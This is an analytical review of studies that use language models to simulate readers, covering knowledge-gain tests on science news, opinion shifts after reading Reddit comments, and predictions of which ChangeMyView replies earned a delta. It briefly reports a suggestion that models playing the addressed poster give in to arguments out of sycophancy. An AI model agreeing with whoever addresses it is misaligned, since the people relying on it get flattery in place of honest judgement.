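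The memory trace is a short text describing what a reader might remember from the article. After reading, the model writes two versions and gives each a probability. The program picks one, and the model answers using that trace, without the article. This lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points. The trace limits what the model can take from the article but not what it already knew, so a simulated reader with an empty trace can still answer the question about cratons.

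Independent evidence supports limiting a simulated reader's memory. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils got 69% right, while the models, told to answer like a typical pupil, got 96% to 99%. Balog and Bakken then had each model note at most four facts from a text, deleted the text, and asked the questions. The gap to the pupils' average fell from 28 points to 4 with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 29 to 13 with the stronger GPT-5.4. The limit of four came from psychological research on working memory, so the improvement didn't come from tuning to the pupils' answers. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as choosing the most important ones, so the models improved because they had less information. Balog and Bakken don't claim that their simulator remembers as a child does.

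Once "I do not know" was available, the simulated readers in *KnowledgeGain* chose it more often than people did and were rarely wrong. People given the same option chose a wrong answer in 41% of cases.

The fourth repair brought those wrong answers back. The model assigns a probability to each option, and the program draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 50% to the right option, 30% to the wrong ones combined and 20% to "I do not know", about half of the simulated readers will get the question right. If the model chose the answer itself, it would pick the most likely option almost every time.

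In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They also compared the model with real respondents on 100 opinion questions. When it answered as one persona after another, 46% of answers would have had to change to match the respondents, compared with 22% when it stated the distribution directly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar result for most general-purpose models, although models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled.

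Soós and colleagues measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p × log(p/q), where p is people's share of each kind of answer and q is the simulator's. It fell from 4.95 to 0.02 over the four repairs, and adding the "I do not know" option produced by far the largest drop, from 4.61 to 0.38. But the divergence is infinite if the simulator never gives a kind of answer that people give, so a tiny number has to replace zero. The published values imply about one in a billion, and most of the drop comes from that choice. When the fit is measured by the share of answers that would have to change for the simulator to match people, stated probabilities helped most (22 points), followed by the memory trace (13) and the "I do not know" option (10). Each repair's contribution might have been different if the repairs had been made in another order.

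### Right totals, wrong questions

The totals match closely, but the errors on individual questions are large. With all four repairs, the MAE for right answers was still 0.329. For "I do not know" it was 0.270, slightly worse than the 0.254 of the first version, which never gave that answer. The simulated readers abstained about as often as people, but largely on different questions. Their knowledge gains correlated with people's at only 0.26.

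It is also unclear which texts the comparison covers. The human figure of 35.2% is the average of the students' scores before and after reading tweets. Across all three kinds of text, the average would be about 45%. The table may therefore show the simulator's performance on tweets, its hardest case.

A separate comparison by reading condition, for the full simulator, gives these errors:

| Condition | KL divergence | MAE, right answers | MAE, "I do not know" |
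|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| After news | 0.021 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| After an abstract | 0.007 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| After a tweet | 0.119 | 0.068 | 0.224 |

Before reading, the simulator is still more accurate than people. The score subtracts accuracy before reading from accuracy afterwards, so if the simulator began 15 points too high and then matched people after reading, the gain from news would shrink from 59 points to 44. After tweets, the simulator chooses "I do not know" too often, perhaps because people are more willing to guess from a short and ambiguous post.

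All four repairs try to make a knowledgeable model act ignorant. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the model to predict what a particular pupil will do, so that it can use its knowledge to find the likely mistake. In one problem, a student walks somewhere at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, and three simulators that played the pupil all gave that answer. The predicting model predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real pupil got the question wrong. On a Brazilian school exam, real students averaged 39%, role-playing models about 82% and the predicting model 38%. The method needs a record of each pupil's earlier answers, which an evaluator of news articles would rarely have.

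### Tuning and testing on the same students

Soós and colleagues derived the five personas and their proportions from the 30 students' answers. They then tuned the simulator's settings separately for each of the four conditions to minimise the KL divergence from those answers. They don't describe holding back any readers or topics for testing, so they appear to have measured the reported fit on the same data they used for tuning.

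Matching these students' totals is a weak test because the simulator can be adjusted to fit them. Each condition has only three totals, which must add up to 100%, and the researchers could change prompts, proportions and thresholds. The individual questions are harder to fit, and the simulator did poorly on them even with familiar data.

Researchers can avoid this problem without recruiting anyone new. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) also adjusted simulated answers to be as varied as people's, but they tested the adjustment on each survey question after fitting it on all the others. Soós and colleagues could have done the same with their 30 topics. They could also have held back some students to measure how closely one group of people predicts another. Balog and Bakken made that comparison with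 two halves of their school classes. The share of pupils who got each question right correlated at 0.895 between the halves, compared with 0.30 between pupils and Llama with its four facts.

### The second human study

The only test on new readers and new articles came from a second study. Soós and colleagues had a model write several news articles for each of many abstracts and kept those with a positive simulated gain. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these articles. Crowdworkers then read articles by the trained model and by a baseline in which Qwen3-4B, without this training, drafts and revises each article. The study covered 20 topics and 640 readings, and crowdworkers took the same six-question test before and after each reading.

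| Measure | Draft and revise | Trained on selected articles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.0% | 42.4% | |
| Right after | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain, people | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |
| Normalised gain, simulated | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.040 |

People preferred the trained model's article in 87% of direct comparisons, most often because it was more accurate. The evidence that they learned more from it is weaker. Accuracy after reading was 2.6 points higher with the trained model's articles, or about one more right answer for every six articles. More than half of that difference existed before anyone read anything, so the gain from reading hardly differed.

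The case for better learning therefore rests on normalised gain, which is sensitive to how researchers calculate it. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide to testing physics students, describes calculating g either from the group's average scores or for each person and then averaging the results. The group averages above give 0.754 and 0.793, a difference of 0.039. The published difference of 0.058 comes from averaging individual results, which gives a lot of weight to people who start with high scores. Someone who slips from five right answers to four, for example, has a g of −1. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) found that normalised gain favours groups that start with higher scores. The trained model's readers started slightly higher here.

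The study also doesn't isolate the simulator's contribution. The trained model may have improved because it learned from finished articles, regardless of which ones the simulator picked. A fair test would have had people read articles by a model trained on the unselected set. Soós and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated readers, whose average gain rose from 0.149 to 0.168. Those readers came from the same simulator that had selected the articles, so the result could reflect the simulator's quirks.

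Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test questions. One question is whether volcanic products between basalt and rhyolite in composition are common at Yellowstone. The trained model's article states that they are absent, while the baseline's article omits this. The information is useful, but selecting articles by their readers' test scores favours whatever the test covers. Soós and colleagues warn that such optimisation could sacrifice nuance and scientific caution.

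The simulator correctly predicted which system would do better, but with only two systems, a random guess would be right half the time. It also underestimated the normalised gains by more than half. The errors reported on the students' data imply a simulated value of at least about 0.5 for news, so the fit did not carry over to the new articles. After the repairs, the simulated readers seem to have learned too little.

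One possible reason is that people saw the questions before reading and could look for the answers, while the simulated reader writes its memory of an article without seeing them. Balog and Bakken found that seeing the question first makes a large difference. When Llama did, its accuracy stayed 24 points too high even though it could keep only two facts.

Simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated across topics. Soós and colleagues therefore use the simulator to rank and filter candidate articles during development, not to replace testing with people. A noisy score can still be useful for this, because a few badly chosen articles among 2,747 training examples do little harm, and human readers evaluate the trained model afterwards.

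## Simulating 391 people's changes of opinion one by one

On the science news questions, a simulated reader could fail by using knowledge that real readers lacked. Opinion questions have no right answers. To predict whether someone will still support universal basic income after reading an argument against it, a simulation has to account for what that person thought beforehand and how easily they change their mind. Pohl and colleagues tested six language models on this task by simulating each of their 391 participants individually.

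### A simulation for every participant

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and were representative of the UK population in sex, age and ethnicity. They rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts as a way to decide football matches, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the statements reversed, for example that there should be no basic income. All participants also rated how familiar they were with each topic.

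For each topic, participants then read three comments from r/ChangeMyView, where posters report which replies changed their minds. The researchers had prepared three packages of comments per topic. One had two comments in favour of the claim and one against, another had the reverse, and the third was more neutral. Each participant received one package at random, gave their stance again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Participants finished with a short survey on their background and personality. The study recorded 1,173 pairs of stances from before and after reading.

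Each model then worked through the same 1,173 cases. The prompt for each case contained a persona with the participant's background, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting stance, followed by the comments the participant had read. The model had to return a new stance, a ranking of the comments, and a reason for the change, written in the participant's voice.

Pairing each person with their own simulation exposes individual errors that averages and distributions would hide. If one participant moves from "agree" to "neutral" and another moves from "neutral" to "agree", a simulator that predicts no change for either will match the group's final distribution of answers exactly but miss both changes. Pairing also ensures that people and models respond to the same texts from the same starting stances, so differences in texts or starting stances can't explain why their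 answers differ.

### Small average differences and large individual errors

The average difference below is the human stance after reading minus the simulated one.

| Model | Average difference | p-value | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
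| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | < 0.001 | 0.90 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If a model has no tendency to err in one direction, each of its errors is as likely to be positive as negative. Pohl and colleagues therefore flipped the signs of the errors at random many times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as far from zero as the actual average. They required a p-value below 0.0083 because they tested six models, and only Llama's difference was significant.

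GPT-5-Mini has the smallest average difference but the second-largest MAE, because its errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. Errors also cancelled across topics. When the researchers split the data by topic and by package of comments, they found differences that the overall average had hidden. A researcher who studied only basic income could therefore get a biased result from a model that looks unbiased in the table.

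Newer or more capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly better than GPT-5.2. Within a model family, though, the larger models had smaller errors.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

For five of the six models, the test found no significant average difference from people. This doesn't show that those models match people on average, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. With only 20 participants, the test would probably have missed Llama's difference too.

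To show a match, they would need an equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be harmless, say 0.1 points, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller than that. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for its average difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. The published p-values are enough to estimate these intervals:

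| Model | Approximate 90% interval | Within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | −0.05 to 0.07 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.07 to 0.03 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 to 0.11 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.11 to −0.01 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.02 to 0.12 | No |

Qwen3 and Claude do not differ significantly from people, but the results do not establish equivalence either. The estimates treat each person's three answers as independent, so the correct intervals may be somewhat wider.

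The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.2 points, all six models would pass, including Llama, whose difference from people is statistically significant. That margin might be fine for a rough opinion survey, but it would be useless for comparing two texts whose effects on readers differ by 0.1 points. Researchers should therefore base the margin on the smallest effect they need to detect, and choose it before they see the data. The MAE needs a separate limit because this test covers only the average difference.

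### A simulator that never changes its mind

The obvious baseline for these MAEs is to predict that each person's stance stays the same, since the starting stance was already in the prompt. The error for each person is then the size of their change, so the baseline's MAE equals the average size of the human changes.

The table of results doesn't include this baseline. Pohl and colleagues show the average human change in a chart and report that the size of the changes has a standard deviation of 0.87. That standard deviation is compatible with quite different averages:

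| Size of change | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% |
| 1 point | 25% | 35% |
| 2 points | 11% | 15% |
| 3 points | 3% | 5% |
| 4 points | 1% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average, and so the baseline's MAE | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the first case, copying the starting stance would beat all six models. In the second, four models would beat this baseline, and Gemini 3 Flash's error would be about a fifth lower than the baseline's. Without the baseline's error for comparison, an MAE of 0.64 is not evidence that a model has predicted anything about how people respond to the comments.

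Repeating the starting stance can predict people's opinions very well over short periods. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of whether spoken conversations with a language model change people's opinions, had a control group that didn't talk to the model. This group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. The correlation was below 1, so people's answers vary a little even when nobody tries to persuade them. All of Pohl and colleagues' participants read comments, so we can't tell how much of the recorded change was this kind of noise, which no simulator could predict.

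The baseline might have done well on the average difference, because the comments hardly changed the overall distribution of stances. But it would be useless for measuring the effects of texts, since it gives every text an effect of zero. A useful simulator has to have a lower error than the baseline and also predict who changes, in which direction, and after reading which text.

### Too neutral and too easily moved

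All six models' post-reading stances were distributed significantly differently from people's. In general, the models chose "neutral" too often and the two extremes too rarely, although Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-Mini were exceptions for "strongly disagree". The average difference doesn't reveal this if both extremes shrink equally, and a text that drove readers to opposite extremes would look less divisive than it is.

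On every topic, the models were also far less likely than people to keep their stance. They usually moved by only one point, whereas people who changed their stance tended to move further. The average size of the change was only slightly larger for the models, so comparing averages misses most of this difference. For example, if two of ten readers move by three points and the rest don't move, the average change is 0.6 points, the same as if six of the ten had moved by one point. In persuasion research, it matters a great deal whether a text moves a few people a lot or most people a little.

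Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to act when a prompt mentions the option of acting, though they didn't test this. Their prompt may also have led the model to assume a change of belief, because it asked for the reason for one. Rerunning the simulation with a neutral request, such as asking for the reason for the final stance, would show how much this wording matters.

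The source of the preference for neutral answers is less clear. It may come from post-training, the later stage of training that makes models helpful and agreeable. "Simulated Readers" tested this with OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, and found no general trend towards better or worse simulation across these stages.

### Which comments people found convincing

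The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each person's ranking of the three comments with a model's. Tau is the share of pairs of comments that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, tau is 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings average zero. The models' averages were close to zero, so they could hardly predict which comments a given person would find convincing.

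Part of this failure was unavoidable because people disagreed widely. Some participants ranked a comment first while others ranked it last, so most comments had an average rank near the middle. Even a simulator given the average rank of every comment would often be wrong about individuals.

The simulated people, however, largely agreed with each other, ranking the same comments high and the same ones low whichever participant they were supposed to be. An evaluator who used them to find the most persuasive of three texts would get a clear winner where real readers were divided.

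### Without the real starting stance

In a further experiment, the models predicted each participant's starting stance from the rest of the persona. All six models' distributions differed significantly from the human one, again with too few extreme answers. The models then read the comments and updated these predicted stances. This time the average difference from people's final stances was significant for every model (p < 0.0001), including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which had come closest before.

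The near-zero differences in the main experiment therefore depended on information that researchers can get only by asking people, which limits how much human labour the method saves. Researchers who have already recruited 391 people and asked for their opinions could show them the text and ask again at little extra cost. The simulation saves more when researchers want to test hundreds of texts on the same people, or texts that they shouldn't show to anyone.

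Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found much the same with 341 participants from an earlier experiment. Those participants had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen how others rated them, and then been able to revise their answers. Twelve open models simulated the participants from demographic and personality data alone. For ten of the models, the distribution of starting beliefs differed significantly from people's. The highest correlation between a model's starting beliefs and those of the individuals it simulated was 0.31.

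The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated. Most models conformed more than people to the average rating they saw. People's changes had a correlation of 0.32 with the gap between that average and their own rating. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight.

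The neutral bias was less consistent in this study. Most of the ordinary models answered "neutral" most often, but all six reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, most often chose "strongly disagree". Their ratings were more spread out than people's. Proma and colleagues point out that two thirds of the statements were false, so the reasoning models may have been better at recognising false statements. If so, they were answering from their own knowledge instead of from the participant's point of view, as models did when they had to interpret someone else's "probable".

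### What the personas added

Pohl and colleagues also removed parts of the persona for three of the models, while keeping the real starting stance and the participant's familiarity with the topic. The average differences from people were:

| Information removed | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
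| Both | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The changes are small and follow no pattern. GPT-5-Mini, for example, did slightly better with neither kind of information than with both.

This comparison is a weak test of personas, because they are meant to help the model distinguish between people. If personas helped a model predict that one participant would be stubborn and another easily swayed, the predictions for both could improve without changing the average difference. The MAE for each version would have been more informative.

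The human data provide better evidence, because demographics and personality had little effect on how much the participants changed their minds. Even a perfect simulator could therefore have gained little from knowing them. Yet agreeableness predicted the changes simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3, and ethnicity and education predicted those simulated by GPT-5.2, although none of these traits had a meaningful effect among the participants.

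Studies of fixed opinions show a similar pattern. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes in the personas explained about 19% of the variation in people's answers. The same attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-Mini's. Both models gave answers typical of a persona's profile, and so missed most of the differences among people who share that profile. Asking a model again with the same persona added only 12% of the variation that the personas left unexplained among people, which was too little to restore these differences.

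The simulated answers correlated with the real individuals' answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-Mini. If the attributes explain only 19% of the variation, even the best possible prediction from them would correlate at only about 0.44. Most of the gap between the simulated and real answers therefore comes from information the personas leave out.

More detail about each person doesn't necessarily bring simulated answers closer to real ones. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested scored 0.748 for accuracy, while personas based on just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The extra detail did help to rank people, raising the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but the twins' answers still varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that personas worked best on questions where people's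 answers varied little, and for respondents with common patterns of answers. Readers with unusual views are therefore the most likely to be missing from a simulated sample.

The kind of detail in a persona seems to matter more than the amount. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) used data from the website Debate.org to compare demographics with people's stances on other issues. Both helped models predict a person's beliefs, and the combination usually worked best. Personas can carry some information about what people believe, even if they provide little about how a text will change those beliefs.

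### Drift over many rounds

Many researchers simulate debates on social media, in which simulated people read each other's posts and update their stances over several rounds. Each round starts from the stances the previous one produced, so Pohl and colleagues worry that errors will build up, a problem they call simulation drift. Even if a simulation begins with real people's stances, the models are soon updating stances they produced themselves, and all six models failed at this. Some researchers start from random stances, so their simulations have this problem from the first round.

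A modest bias can grow quickly over repeated rounds. Suppose that in each round 10% of the people who strongly agree soften their stance, but the simulator softens 20%, and nobody moves back. After one round, 90% of the people and 80% of the simulated people still strongly agree, an error of 10 percentage points. After five rounds, the figures are 59% and 33%, an error of 26 points.

Pohl and colleagues studied a single update, so they inferred the drift rather than measuring it. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from longer exchanges. The researchers recorded 697 groups of four people discussing a controversial topic over three rounds, and simulated each participant from their demographics, real starting opinion and first post. The simulated groups ended up much closer to agreement than the human ones. Training three small models on the human discussions reduced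 the excess agreement, even on topics outside the training data, but the models still didn't change their opinions as people did.

Drift becomes a concern when a simulated reader goes through a series of articles or a long conversation, because only the first starting stance comes from a person. A reader given a single text doesn't have this problem as long as its starting stance is real.

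## Predicting which arguments changed a Reddit poster's view

Pohl and colleagues took their comments from the forum r/ChangeMyView, where users also mark which replies persuaded them. A user posts an opinion with reasons for it, others argue against it, and the poster awards a delta (Δ) to any reply that changed their view. For *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. The deltas come from people who really held the opinion and had asked others to challenge it.

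Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used this record to test eight language models as simulated posters. They took 3,016 replies that had earned a delta directly, without further discussion, and paired each with a random reply to the same post that had not earned one. They had the models judge each reply separately. They told the model that it was the poster and gave it the post, then the reply as a challenger's argument, but no other information about the poster. The model had to say whether the reply had changed its view, so that the original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe".

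### Agreement slightly above chance

Cohen's kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, and the error rates ranged from 46.1% to 41.1%. These are the same result in two forms. Half of the replies have a delta, so if a model accepts a share q of all replies, the agreement expected by chance is

P_e = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is. With an error rate of e, the observed agreement is 1 − e, and so

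κ = (1 − e − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 2e

GPT-5.5, the best model, had an error rate of 41.1%, which gives a kappa of 1 − 2 × 0.411 = 0.178. A coin flip has an error rate of 50% and a kappa of zero, so GPT-5.5 got about nine more replies per hundred right than a coin flip would.

With balanced labels, kappa also equals the share of successful replies that a model accepts minus the share of unsuccessful ones. The published error rates give these figures for three of the models:

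| Model, as the poster | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Error rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 44.3% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 43.5% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 45.6% | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues call GLM-4.7 resistant because it mostly errs by rejecting successful replies, and Gemini receptive because it mostly errs by accepting unsuccessful ones. Of the other models, two were resistant and three receptive. The error rates hardly show this difference, but in a simulated debate, about a third of the replies would persuade GLM-4.7 and four fifths would persuade Gemini.

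Only about 2% of comments on the real forum earn a delta (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020, *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*). Suppose GLM-4.7 judged 1,000 comments, 20 of them successful, and accepted successful and unsuccessful comments at the same rates as before. It would accept about 8 of the 20 successful comments and 263 of the other 980, and its kappa would fall from 0.11 to 0.02.

### Errors that the models share

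The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value, between GLM-4.7 and Gemini, was slightly higher than the kappa between GPT-5.5 and the posters. That lowest value is low mainly because Gemini accepted many more replies than GLM-4.7. The published figures imply that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted, compared with the 80% expected by chance. The two models seem to judge much the same replies persuasive, but GLM-4.7 has a higher threshold for accepting them.

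Averaging several models would cancel some of their errors, since a resistant model and a receptive one accept about the right number of replies on average, but it can't cancel an error that all the models make. We can write a model's error on reply j as b_j + u_j, where b_j is common to all the models and u_j is specific to each model. The average error over N models is then b_j plus the average of the u_j terms, and only the second part shrinks as N grows.

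Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error models share on a different task, estimating quantities that are hard to look up. Different models' errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.591. With a correlation of ρ, N answers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65, and adding more could never raise that above 1.69. When copies of a model debated their answers, the answers moved closer together but the shared error stayed the same.

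Yes-or-no judgements have the same problem. Suppose two models each accept half of the replies, are each wrong on 44% of all replies, and agree with each other at a kappa of 0.4. They are then both wrong on the same 29% of replies, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. Voting doesn't help when most of the models make the same mistake. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best three-model jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Stronger models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

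### What sways people and models

To find out where the judgements differ, Chen and colleagues predicted the posters' deltas and the models' decisions from features of the text. In these results, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature makes acceptance more likely, and a ratio below 1 means that it makes acceptance less likely:

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
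| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Both people and models favour long replies with links. They differ most clearly on vocabulary, with people responding better to replies that bring in new content and models preferring replies that stay close to the original post. Tan and colleagues had also found that different wording was the best single predictor of a delta. An evaluator who used these models to choose between two arguments would tend to pick the one that mostly repeats the poster's terms.

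The evidence on assertive wording is weaker. The odds ratio for people is only 1.07, and Tan and colleagues found more hedges in successful replies, although those replies were also longer. The odds ratios for lists are almost identical for people and models, but Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more responsive to formatting. The ratio for models is significant partly because it is based on eight times as many judgements.

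The study also compares how features of the original post affected models and people. For example, models were more likely to change their view when the post often used "I" and "my". The human labels can't show an effect like this, because the pairing guarantees that half of the sampled replies to every post were successful. Some posters may therefore be easier to persuade, as the models' results suggest, even though the human data show no difference.

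Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded the poster 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. Only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so the human figure could plausibly be from 29% to 54%. The models seem to underweight emotion, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The evidence on credibility comes from replies that combine it with other appeals. About 900 replies used all three appeals, and they persuaded 57% of real posters and 66% of simulated ones. Part of that gap may arise because several models accept too many replies of any kind. Only about a dozen replies relied on credibility alone, and they persuaded real and simulated posters at about the same rate.

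"Emotion" is also a broad label that includes empathy. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) separated the two in the same corpus. Concessions and empathy made a delta more likely, while emotional appeals and claims to authority had no significant effect. The models may therefore be undervaluing replies that show understanding for the poster, rather than replies that try to stir up feelings.

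### From poster to observer

In a second version of the prompt, the model was an impartial observer who had to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The rest of the wording stayed almost the same. All eight models accepted fewer replies, both successful and unsuccessful, and all became resistant. Gemini's acceptance rate fell the most, from 84% to 24% for successful replies and from 75% to 17% for unsuccessful ones.

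This didn't make Gemini more accurate, and its error rate rose from 45.6% to 46.8%. Its answers as poster and as observer matched for only 41% of the replies, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7. Given how many replies Gemini accepted in each role, 41% is about the highest match possible, so as poster it must have accepted nearly all the replies it accepted as observer. The new prompt mostly raised the threshold for accepting a reply.

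Across the models, acceptance fell by 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that used logic and by 14 to 20 points for the others. The effects of most textual features also moved closer to those measured in people, but the largest correction was to the effect of post length, for which the human benchmark means little. The effect of reply length moved further from the human one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first prompt encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. When the model plays the poster, the challenger's argument is addressed to it, and giving in is the agreeable response. People tend to show the opposite pattern, called the third-person effect, in which they expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. Whatever the cause, rewording the prompt can change the share of simulated readers who accept an argument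 from 80% to 20%, so that share can't be used to estimate how many people the argument would persuade.

### What a missing delta means

A delta is good evidence that a reply changed the poster's mind, but a reply may lack one for several reasons. For example, the poster may never have read it. Tan and colleagues guarded against this by using only discussions with at least ten challengers, in which the poster was still answering after at least three unsuccessful attempts. Chen and colleagues describe no such filter, but they acknowledge that some replies without a delta may have persuaded the poster after further discussion.

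The timing of a reply also matters. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Guo and colleagues describe a poster who thought random encounters were a bad feature of video games. The poster ignored one challenger's reply that people liked them. After others had argued that random encounters made games addictive, another challenger repeated that some people enjoy them, and the poster's view changed. To predict both outcomes correctly, a model that judged each reply separately would have to accept one and reject the other, although they make the same point.

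Unread replies alone can't explain the low agreement. A perfect judge of persuasiveness would have an error rate as high as GPT-5.5's 41.1% only if about 82% of the replies without a delta were in fact persuasive.

A more serious problem is that each label records only one person's reaction. Suppose that half of the replies would each persuade 60% of people who hold the poster's opinion, and the other half would each persuade 40%. A simulated reader that knew these percentages exactly would accept the first half and reject the second. It would still mispredict the reactions of 40% of individual posters, giving a kappa of 0.2. This reader would accurately measure a text's average effect, but its kappa would be barely higher than GPT-5.5's.

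### How well people predict the delta

To interpret a kappa of 0.178, we need to know how well other people do on the same task. Chen and colleagues don't report this, but earlier work on the corpus gives some indication. In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown (2018) showed crowdworkers 200 discussions, each with one successful and one unsuccessful argument. Three people judged whether each argument would convince the poster, then chose the more convincing of the two. They had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify their answers.

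The crowdworkers' majority vote was right for 57.1% of the single arguments (95% interval roughly 52% to 62%). With balanced labels, that is a kappa of 0.14, in the middle of the models' range, and the interval covers all eight models' scores. The comparison is imperfect because the crowdworkers saw everything a challenger had written in the exchange, whereas the models saw only the first reply. Even so, it gives no reason to think the models predict a stranger's reaction worse than untrained people do.

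Other methods have done better on this corpus, although the test sets differ:

| Method | Judging single arguments | Choosing from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompted models (Chen and colleagues) | 53.9–58.9% | |
| Crowdworkers (Hidey and McKeown) | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Neural network trained on the forum (Hidey and McKeown) | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| Prompted model (Arnaudo and colleagues) | | 56.9% |
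| Reply length alone (Arnaudo and colleagues) | | 59.3% |
| Tan and colleagues' features (Arnaudo and colleagues) | | 63.8% |

The last three rows come from *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026). The crowdworkers' 54.8% is doubtful, since Hidey and McKeown's breakdown by subject implies an average of about 69%. But the trained network's results show that the text contains information about the outcome that the prompted models don't use, and counting words did at least as well as asking a model which reply had won.

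In the second human study, Guo and colleagues had 29 US military reservists rate how persuasive they found the comments in 72 discussions. A randomly chosen comment with a delta had a higher average rating than a randomly chosen comment without one about 77% of the time, which is much better than the crowdworkers' results would suggest. However, the reservists also rated the posters' own comments, and posters can't give themselves deltas. If the calculation includes these comments, it may make the task look easier than it is. The reservists also gave their own opinion of each comment rather than predicting the poster's reaction.

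How well people can do this task therefore remains uncertain. They might do about as well as the models or much better, and finding out would require asking them Chen and colleagues' question about the same replies. The difference in vocabulary doesn't depend on the result. Unpredictable posters would weaken the link between new content and persuasion, but they wouldn't make the models prefer replies with less new content.

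## Simulated targets in persuasion tests and the ranking of models

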